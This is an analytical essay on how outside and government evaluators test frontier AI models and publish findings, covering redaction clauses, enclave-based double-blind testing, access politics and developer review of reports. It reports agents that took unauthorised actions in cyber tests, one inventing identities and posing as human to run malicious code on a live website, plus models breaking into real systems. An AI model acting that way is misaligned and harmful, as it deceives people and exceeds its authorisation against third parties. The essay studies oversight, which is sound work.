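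Which of these audiences should have access depends on the material, so they cannot be ranked simply from least to most trusted. If testers find a working jailbreak, the developer needs the exact prompt, a trusted foreign institute may need it to test similar models, and the public needs only a general description. The test questions, however, should be withheld from the developer. A contract should therefore list who receives each kind of material, rather than only define a "full" and a "redacted" report.

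Brundage and colleagues propose giving different readers different versions of the audit report, mainly to protect the company's secrets. The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The company could then publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Letting the evaluator write the public version, as Charnock and colleagues propose, seems safer, because a company's summary can be fair and still leave the worst finding until the last paragraph.

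### Testing a model without exchanging secrets

Some tests may not require either side to show its secrets to a person. CAISI and OpenMined have agreed to research such methods using OpenMined's software, PySyft. NIST plans to use the results in voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI, including its effects on jobs and productivity. Those measurements may involve a third party's confidential data, such as an employer's staff records.

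*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes one version. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts the data in its memory so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The paper gives the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both inspect a simple program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything. They enter their balances only after checking that the enclave is running exactly that program.

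An AI test is harder because the programs themselves may contain secrets. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them rents and starts an enclave, usually from a cloud company. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature, and any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
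4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can supply a dummy version for the other to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its real material in encrypted form, and may black out sensitive lines of its code.
6. Each side reads the visible part of the other's code. PySyft's tools check that the hidden lines use only approved commands, none of which can send data out. Both sides then approve the test.
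7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose.

The evaluator tests the model without receiving it or showing the developer the questions. Keeping the questions from the developer would remove a weakness in ordinary testing, where they usually pass through the developer's systems. Trask and colleagues cite evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

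The method has advanced since 2024, when Anthropic and AISI tried it on the 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, both public. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that trial did not achieve the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. In the 2026 pilot, which did use real secrets, AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

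The pilot still required more trust than the seven steps suggest. Google could not easily rewrite all of Gemini's code with open components, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect every part. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint, and the enclave ran on Google's cloud. In principle, a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection, but here the cloud company also owned the model under test. An enclave rented from one of Google's competitors would have been more convincing.

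Enclaves work well for a fixed set of questions, but they can't replace an interview with an engineer or a search through incident records. The largest models would need many linked machines, an arrangement the pilot did not try. CAISI and any developer that used the method would still need a publication clause to settle which results are released. The technical report on the pilot, for example, describes the set-up but doesn't give Gemini's scores.

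### An illustrative publication clause

The following hypothetical clause combines a deadline like NIST's, the narrow grounds for redaction that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed (according to Charnock and colleagues), and the arbitration that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

> 1. The evaluator sends the developer a draft of its report. Within 21 days, the developer may point out errors and mark passages it wants removed. The evaluator decides which corrections to make and publishes the developer's reply to the rest.
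> 2. The developer may ask to remove a passage only if it would reveal (a) how the developer trains its models or the working details of a safeguard; (b) the abilities of an unreleased model, until its release; (c) confidential information about a customer or other outsider; (d) legal advice; or (e) a usable method of attack, until a fix makes it harmless. The developer must explain who could use the passage and how. Embarrassment is not a ground for removal.
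> 3. The developer may not remove the dates and purpose of the review, the state of the safeguards during testing, any refusal of access, or the evaluator's overall conclusion in general terms.
> 4. The evaluator marks every removal, names the ground for it and states whether the missing passage affects the conclusion.
> 5. If the two sides disagree about a passage, a referee decides within 14 days whether to print, reword or remove it. The two sides choose the referee before the review begins, split the fee equally, and give the referee the full text in confidence.
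> 6. If the developer misses the 21-day deadline, the evaluator may publish the draft, except for methods of attack. If a dispute is still open after the deadline, the evaluator may publish the report without the disputed passage and add it later if the referee agrees.
> 7. Nothing in this clause prevents a legally required or protected report to the authorities.

Under Item 6, a disputed passage stays out of the report while the referee considers it, because nobody can undo a leak. The rest of the report still appears on time.

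Suppose a developer wants to remove the score at which its filter blocks an answer and the fact that the filter missed 12 of 100 harmful requests. The evaluator removes the blocking score under ground (a). The developer argues that publishing the number of misses would encourage attackers, but a count of failures is not a method of attack, so the evaluator refers the dispute to the referee. Meanwhile, the evaluator can report that the filter missed a significant share of harmful requests. If the referee rules on time, the dispute delays publication of the exact number by two weeks.

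A government testing institute would have to add classified information as a ground for removing passages from the report, and a private referee could not overrule an official's decision to classify something. The institute would also have to tell the developer that a removed passage stays in its files and may still be subject to freedom-of-information law.

### Who checks the reviewer?

Readers who cannot see the evidence still have to trust somebody else's account of it. Higher levels of assurance make this problem worse in one respect, because more of the evidence is secret. The auditor relies less on the company, but the public relies more on the auditor. Outside auditors had approved the accounts of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

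Money is the most obvious source of bias, even when no fee depends on the result, as at OpenAI. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. AI auditors could easily exceed that limit because there are so few leading developers. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, and they want progress on alternatives well before then. An industry levy distributed by an independent body might work.

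They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created to oversee accounting firms after Enron. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Until such a body exists, evaluators mostly have to police themselves. SecureBio, for example, applies published principles to all its model assessments, building on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Published rules help readers spot a breach only if the evidence of it is also public.

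Government reviewers do not depend on developers' fees, but they answer to the government. CAISI's experience since June 2026 shows that an official reviewer can keep its access and still lose its freedom to publish. A private evaluator with a contractual right to publish is harder for a government to silence, but developers can influence it more easily if it relies on their fees. It would be sensible to have both a government reviewer and a private evaluator assess the most dangerous models.

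Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a particular statement about a private system without revealing anything else. The method still requires too much computation to be practical at scale. It also works only for statements that can be specified in advance, so an auditor would still have to work out which question to ask next.

A more practical check is to repeat some of the audits. The oversight body could give a second team the same access, withhold the first team's conclusions, and publish how often the two agree. If pairs of auditors regularly reached different conclusions from the same evidence, the public would know to distrust their reports without seeing any trade secrets. Agreement would be less conclusive, since both teams might miss the same problems or depend on the same clients. Repeating an audit would also roughly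 double its cost, so the body would have to repeat only a sample, preferably chosen at random and without telling the first team.

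## Does publication cost governments their access to models?

Confidential testing with public findings works only if developers keep cooperating after reading the findings. Defenders of secrecy say developers might not, and the judges in *Critical Mass* accepted a similar argument about nuclear safety reports. The record of the American and British institutes is a rough test, and it gives little support to the claim that a developer will withdraw after an unflattering report. But both institutes have published so selectively that their experience cannot show what full publication would do.

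A developer can also respond in ways that are hard to see. It can give an institute access to a model for one week instead of three, leave the safeguards on, or ask for stricter terms next time. Outsiders usually learn only whether an institute tested a model, and sometimes they don't learn even that much.

### What the agreements say

The US government has not published the text of any of its five agreements with developers. When NIST announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, it said it planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, but did not mention confidentiality or publication. It later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which clauses changed.

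When NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said they were meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. It did not list informing the public as a purpose. This omission is weak evidence about the agreements' terms, because the 2024 announcement contained no promise of publication either, and two public reports followed within four months.

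The British government's published memoranda with three developers contain no terms on publication or trade secrets. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the science department and the company agree to continue their research through AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions a possible "technical information sharing programme". DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is the most specific. It lasts 36 months and promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's advanced models, but its only rules on handling data concern privacy.

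All three memoranda are voluntary and "not legally binding", and they do not affect any binding agreements. The rules for a particular test are therefore probably in a separate contract. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic likewise has no legal effect and lets the parties make "separate arrangements" for specific work (Australian Government, 2026).

The best public clue to the missing terms comes from OpenAI's answers to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. OpenAI named the American and British institutes among the outside testers of its o3 model. It described results from tests before release as "under NDA / require prior approval", much as in its contracts with private evaluators. Tests on the released model needed no approval. OpenAI did not say whether governments had better terms. If they did not, an institute that wanted to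 publish without permission would have had to repeat its tests after release.

In February 2024, AISI said it would publish selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information, according to the trade association techUK (2024). The government is also reluctant to say which models AISI receives. In January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked whether AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. He declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, and added that AISI aims to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

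### What reached the public

These are the main reports in which either institute presented test results on particular models or summarised its testing:

| Date | Publisher | Subject | Did the institute need the developer's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AISI | Five unnamed models | No |
| November 2024 | Both | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes, for testing before release |
| December 2024 | Both | OpenAI's o1 | Yes, for testing before release |
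| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek models | No |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | No |
| December 2025 | AISI | Trends from two years of testing | For some models |
| 2026 (tested in April) | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No |
| 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | No |
| July 2026 | Both | Kimi K3 | No |
| August 2026 | AISI | Misbehaviour by agents using Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, for the versions it tested |
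| December 2026 | AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, for testing before release |

The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are the clearest examples of what the American agreements could produce. The two institutes tested each model before its release and published under their own names about four weeks after release for Claude and two weeks after for o1. Neither company ended its agreement, but CAISI does not appear to have published another such report on an American model.

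Only a small share of CAISI's evaluation work had reached the public by May 2026, though the exact share is uncertain. The table contains at most five CAISI reports from the period up to then, or about one for every eight of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed. The share may be lower, because NIST gave the figure while describing work under its agreements with developers. The count may therefore leave out the Chinese models, in which case only the two joint reports belong in the comparison. The share may also be higher, because one report can draw on several evaluations and CAISI may have counted each early version of a model separately.

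Some findings reach the public through the developers. In September 2025, NIST reported that CAISI's work had led to security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details. Developers also summarise outside tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows evaluators its summaries before release but has "the final say" on what a system card contains.

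This makes it hard to judge CAISI by its absence from the lists of vulnerabilities in the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. CAISI may have found nothing that AISI had missed, it may have wanted its findings kept private, or the developers may have left them out.

### Why CAISI publishes on Chinese models

Every CAISI report in the table from 2025 onward covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. The simplest explanation is that CAISI doesn't need permission to test them. The administration also has a political reason to welcome reports that American products are better. NIST found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the leaders.

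Some of the findings are favourable. NIST found that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese models it had tested, although the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison.

CAISI can use American models already on sale as any customer can, and it compares Chinese models with them. If lack of permission to test American models were the only obstacle, CAISI could still publish separate reports on the released versions, but the table contains none after 2024. CAISI may want to avoid upsetting the companies that lend it unreleased models, or its superiors may prefer criticism of Chinese products. The first motive would mean that officials fear losing access, but it would not show that the fear is justified.

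Reports on Chinese models also show how American models perform. The Kimi K3 assessment included a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Four closed models had completed the whole attack in earlier tests, and the two best did so in six and seven of their ten attempts. Readers could therefore learn that American models were much better at hacking. This makes it harder to argue that any published score for an American model would endanger cooperation, although a group average is less embarrassing than a named result.

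### AISI's access while it published more

AISI was cautious in its first published results, in May 2024, which identified five models only by colour, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* describes the models as publicly available, so AISI did not need the developers' consent to test them. It was still seeking early access to other models at the time. OpenAI and Meta had reportedly not yet let it test their next models, and Meta's Nick Clegg complained about companies having to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. Developers were therefore reluctant to give access before AISI had published anything that could have put them off.

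AISI has since become much bolder about what it publishes. In December 2026, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network and had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. AISI published the results about two weeks after the model's release, and OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

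AISI's rate of testing does not seem to have fallen in its first two years. It tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, 2024) and over 30 in total by October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That is about 15 a year, although the totals do not show how many models it received before release. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

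Much of what AISI published in that period was easy for developers to accept. Its December 2025 trends report combined results from many models. For example, success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The trends report also contained good news for developers, since AISI's testers had needed minutes to find a general-purpose jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. Even the GPT-6.2 result was partly an advertisement, since it may impress customers who want a capable model.

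### The missing model of September 2026

In early August 2026, AISI reported that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests, some directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval to run malicious code on a live website, The Indian Express reported. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. It was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

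Only the timing fits the theory that governments lose access to models by publishing. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to no organisation outside the United States and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Both companies had appeared in the same critical report, but OpenAI continued to share models with AISI. A grudge against AISI would also not explain why Anthropic withheld the model from every other foreign organisation.

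A request from the US government is a better explanation. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cites Politico. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. None of the reported reasons concerned AISI's publications.

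The official's claim of a consistent policy is doubtful because Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes the request as a change in policy. The public does not know whether officials made the request before Mythos 5.1 came out. But Anthropic already had strong reasons to be careful. Earlier in the year, the US government had stopped it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The Pentagon had also labelled it a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

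The White House reversed its request in October, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI's decision to let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra is useful evidence because it came after both the critical August report and a period when the company had a good excuse to stop sharing models. Anthropic's conduct since October matters even more, because the White House request no longer explains a refusal.

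AISI's August report was a fairly mild test of whether developers would tolerate publication, because it added to what the companies had already begun to disclose. OpenAI had admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Developers might react more strongly to a report that revealed a serious danger they had denied.

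### Other reasons to keep sharing with Britain

AISI may keep its access because it is more useful to developers than CAISI, not because publication is harmless. Transformer found in July 2026 that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratio counts a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years, which raises its funding for the year to about $15 million. A larger staff can run longer tests, build better tools and find more faults. OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed dozens of problems that AISI identified, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. A developer might accept an awkward report in return for that much free help.

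In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, De Zoete credits AISI's "trusted relationships" with developers. He has an obvious reason to say so, but trust could explain why developers accept publication from AISI that they might resist from a newer institute. If so, another government could not safely publish similar reports without first building similar relationships.

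Developers also want to sell to the British government and influence its rules. Anthropic is building an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Google DeepMind's memorandum discusses a version of Gemini for government departments. Although the memorandum says that taking part will not help the company win contracts, good relations are still valuable. Companies may also cooperate to avoid being forced to. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation.

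CAISI's experience supports the same point. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while fighting the federal government in court. If a company keeps providing models during such a dispute, one critical report seems unlikely to make it stop. But CAISI had gone more than a year without publishing a report of its own on an American developer's unreleased model. The companies that signed or renewed agreements in 2026 may have expected CAISI to continue not publishing such reports, or insisted on it.

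### Compelled access under European law

The European Union can require developers to give it access to their models. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance with the law when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can then demand access through an external connection or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

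In return, Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as inspections, legal proceedings and national security. They may request only strictly necessary data, which they must keep secure and delete once they no longer need it. This duty is firmer than NIST's promise of "best efforts", and it applies whether or not the developer has marked a file as confidential.

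Article 78 does not give the developer a right to approve the findings. It preserves the authorities' power to exchange information and issue warnings, and incorporates exceptions from EU trade secrets law, such as the one for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. The Commission could therefore probably publish that a filter missed 12 of 100 harmful requests while withholding the filter's design. A developer might argue that the number is confidential business information too. Article 78 does not define that term, so a court may have to decide.

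Compulsory access makes publication less risky for the tester but does not remove the risk. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when CAISI and AISI do some of their most useful work. A developer can also delay a European launch, or comply with a demand without volunteering anything more. The Commission can order a company to provide a model, but would find it much harder to make the company's engineers suggest the most promising attacks, as a cooperative team might in a weekly call.

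A voluntary institute might benefit from compulsory powers held in reserve. A developer would gain less by threatening to leave over a report if it knew that leaving would lead to a formal demand. But lawyers might then supervise every exchange, including those that had previously worked well. European experience is too recent to show which effect is stronger.

### What evidence would decide the question?

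The most useful evidence would be a record of access. For every major model, an institute would list when it asked for access, what the developer provided, how long the testers had, and whether the safeguards were off. It would also list its publications, so that outsiders could see whether access worsened after a critical report. The British government's worries about commercial and security sensitivities justify delaying publication of the record, perhaps by a year, but they are a weak reason never to publish it.

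The institutes should also publish the confidentiality and publication clauses from their agreements, with the models' names and technical details removed. Without those clauses, nobody can tell whether CAISI's silence about American models before June 2026 came from its contracts or its own caution. The halt that month offers another possible comparison. If publication reduces access, developers should have since become more generous with access for CAISI than for AISI. But the White House changed its testing rules at the same time, so any difference could easily have another cause.

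A planned trial would be more convincing. AISI could announce that, from a certain date, it would publish a short report on every model it tests, on the day the model is released. It could begin with half the developers and add the rest a year later. Comparing the two groups would help separate the effect of publication from political changes that affect both.

Even this would detect only a large effect, because there are so few models. Suppose AISI asks for 15 models in the year before the new policy and 15 in the year after, and developers refuse two requests in the first year and four in the second. If the policy made no difference, at least four of the six refusals would still fall in the second year about one time in three. No refusals in the first year and five in the second would be much stronger evidence, because all five would fall in the second year by chance only about 2% of the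 time.

Counting refusals would also miss the reports that an institute softened or dropped to keep a developer happy. If officials publish only what companies will tolerate, no company needs to withdraw, and publication will seem not to reduce access. Cases in which a developer objected and the institute published anyway are more informative. An institute could record each objection and ask any developer that later refuses a test to explain why in writing. With so few models, a handful of these explanations might be more useful than several years of counting refusals.

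## Does a developer's review change what is published?

A developer that gives evaluators access to its models can still influence what they publish. It can remove secrets from a draft, delay publication, or insist on approving the text. Evaluators may also leave out unflattering material without being asked, to stay on good terms with the company. In the known cases, developers have removed a great deal of evidence from reports but have not stopped evaluators from publishing critical conclusions. Those cases are much weaker evidence about changes in tone or criticisms that evaluators chose not to make.

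### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR studied the pace of AI research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

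METR used both rights. It reported that it could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

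The published report still contains many details about Anthropic's models and their development. Most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR could also publish the code names of three unreleased models and roughly when their training ended.

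This pattern fits Anthropic's explanation. A rival can learn from the published figures how fast Anthropic is moving, but not how to match it.

The redactions probably do the most harm on the question of what might slow progress. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Other researchers had good reason to want to check it, because METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information and was not confident in its final view.

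METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the study of how people might lose control of AI is too young for "auditing" to mean much. Companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. A financial auditor's opinion can be short because investors know which accounting rules the auditor applied. AI evaluators have no such rules yet, and other researchers can hardly help develop them without seeing the evidence. This is a serious problem for the auditing model, at least on questions where experts disagree.

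Members of the British Parliament did not get to see the missing evidence either. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information because it was highly commercially sensitive. White described the difficulty of verifying METR's work as a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic could have limited the risk of a leak by offering a few members a private briefing, but the letter did not include such an offer.

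### A public report and its private version

Readers can see a marked redaction, but they can detect a softened sentence only if someone has read both versions, as METR did with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

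The public sentence was consistent with the estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2, or that Anthropic was unsure whether the true figure was above or below it. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

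Anthropic had the right to redact that review too, and the criticism still appeared. In October 2025, METR judged the redactions in an earlier Anthropic risk report justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions and found that Anthropic had wrongly labelled one of them as intellectual property. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the small sample and question wording made the results nearly useless as evidence about the level of risk.

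These reviews are fairly good evidence that an evaluator can still publish harsh verdicts when the developer has a broad right to redact, at least if the evaluator may disclose that material is missing. However, they all involve one evaluator, METR, and one developer, Anthropic, which chose to invite METR back.

The February report also shows that counting redactions is a poor measure of secrecy, because a developer can leave evidence out of a report instead of redacting it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report contained no specific redactions for METR to assess. But it relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, which Anthropic summarised without publishing the evidence. METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

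### When the developer approves the text

METR worked under stricter terms when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed this in a note on its independence.

Sato, a METR employee, later listed online what the two sides had taken out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of the omissions had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

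The list is specific, and nothing on it sounds like a suppressed finding. But Sato's employer wrote the report and was still bound by the agreement, and no outsider can compare the draft with the published text. An approval right can also affect a report before the developer reads it, because the evaluator knows it will need the developer's approval. OpenAI's published contract excerpts from 2025 show that it has the same right over most of its private evaluators' work.

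METR has since obtained better terms. In early 2026 it studied the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could decide what non-public information METR disclosed but had no right to approve the public report. To notify them, METR sent a draft a week before the planned publication date, then made small corrections and added some information they had suggested.

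Anthropic still requires its lowest tier of evaluators to get permission before publishing. NDTV reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over outside reviewers' publications, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open during them. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access.

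A well-known evaluator can make such demands more easily than a small one. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has tried to establish a common minimum through AEF-1, a standard on access, independence and transparency. Such a standard can help a small evaluator refuse a bad clause without seeming to accuse the developer of anything. It works only if the evaluator is willing to turn down the job and the developer cannot easily find another evaluator that will accept the clause.

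None of these cases involves a long delay. METR published its findings on Anthropic a week after the assessment ended, well within the 30 days that NIST allows consortium members to check a draft. But a report that a developer held back for a year would be much harder to find, because the evaluator might be forbidden to mention it.

### What evaluators leave out themselves

METR's account of its early 2026 study is the best direct evidence of self-censorship. METR wrote that its dependence on strong relationships with companies affected both the study's design and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment.

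Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary good editing, but an evaluator might do this only when the claim is unflattering. If it cuts weak criticisms and keeps weak compliments, the report will be more favourable than the evidence supports, even though each decision was defensible. METR does not say whether it held favourable claims to the same standard.

The study's redaction rule had a similar weakness. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. It also removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and did not tell readers where.

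The agreement also let any company withdraw without public notice until it had approved the release of its information. The published report covers four companies, and it would look the same if a fifth had joined, disliked what METR found and left. METR offered this option to persuade companies to take part in an experiment with no established template, and it stands by its conclusions. The option seems reasonable for a pilot. If it became permanent, it would make the industry's results look better than they are, because the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to leave.

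METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. The pressure it describes therefore comes mainly from its need for access, and banning fees would not remove it. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely learn from public information on AI testing "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

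METR described its compromises in unusual detail, but this doesn't show that it censors itself more than other evaluators do. An evaluator that made the same compromises without disclosing them would appear more independent.

### Testers who have no agreement

A researcher who waits for a model's release can test it as an ordinary customer and publish without showing the developer a draft. But customers have to accept the terms of service, some of which could discourage testing.

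*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It reports that six have terms that explicitly restrict benchmarking or prohibit certain competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside evaluation.

The count of six companies out of nine combines two kinds of clause. Some clauses forbid customers to publish test results, which directly restricts an evaluator. Others forbid customers to use a model to build a competing product. These do not stop a university from publishing a safety score, but they might worry a laboratory that also trains its own models, or a firm whose testing software competes with one of the developer's products. Six is therefore the number of companies whose terms might deter some testers, and the number that forbid benchmarking outright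 may be much smaller.

The study also covers only what companies publish, not how they enforce their terms. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access for breaching its terms but still allowed safety evaluations, so a company can enforce a commercial restriction without blocking safety tests. But a graduate student cannot count on such an exception in advance and has no legal department to argue for one. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest, which would be a small concession for developers who do not intend to use these clauses against safety researchers.

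Their main finding concerns changes that a provider can make to a model after release without announcing them, such as adjusting a filter or the standing instructions. Seven of the nine companies publish numerical safety results, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in use today is the one described in those results. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. Only five companies document a way for customers to request one fixed version.

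One person scored the companies, using public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores could be slightly off, but the authors searched specifically for counterexamples wherever every company scored zero. Their finding also makes delay more harmful, because if a developer holds up a report for four months, the score may by then describe a model that nobody can use or test again.

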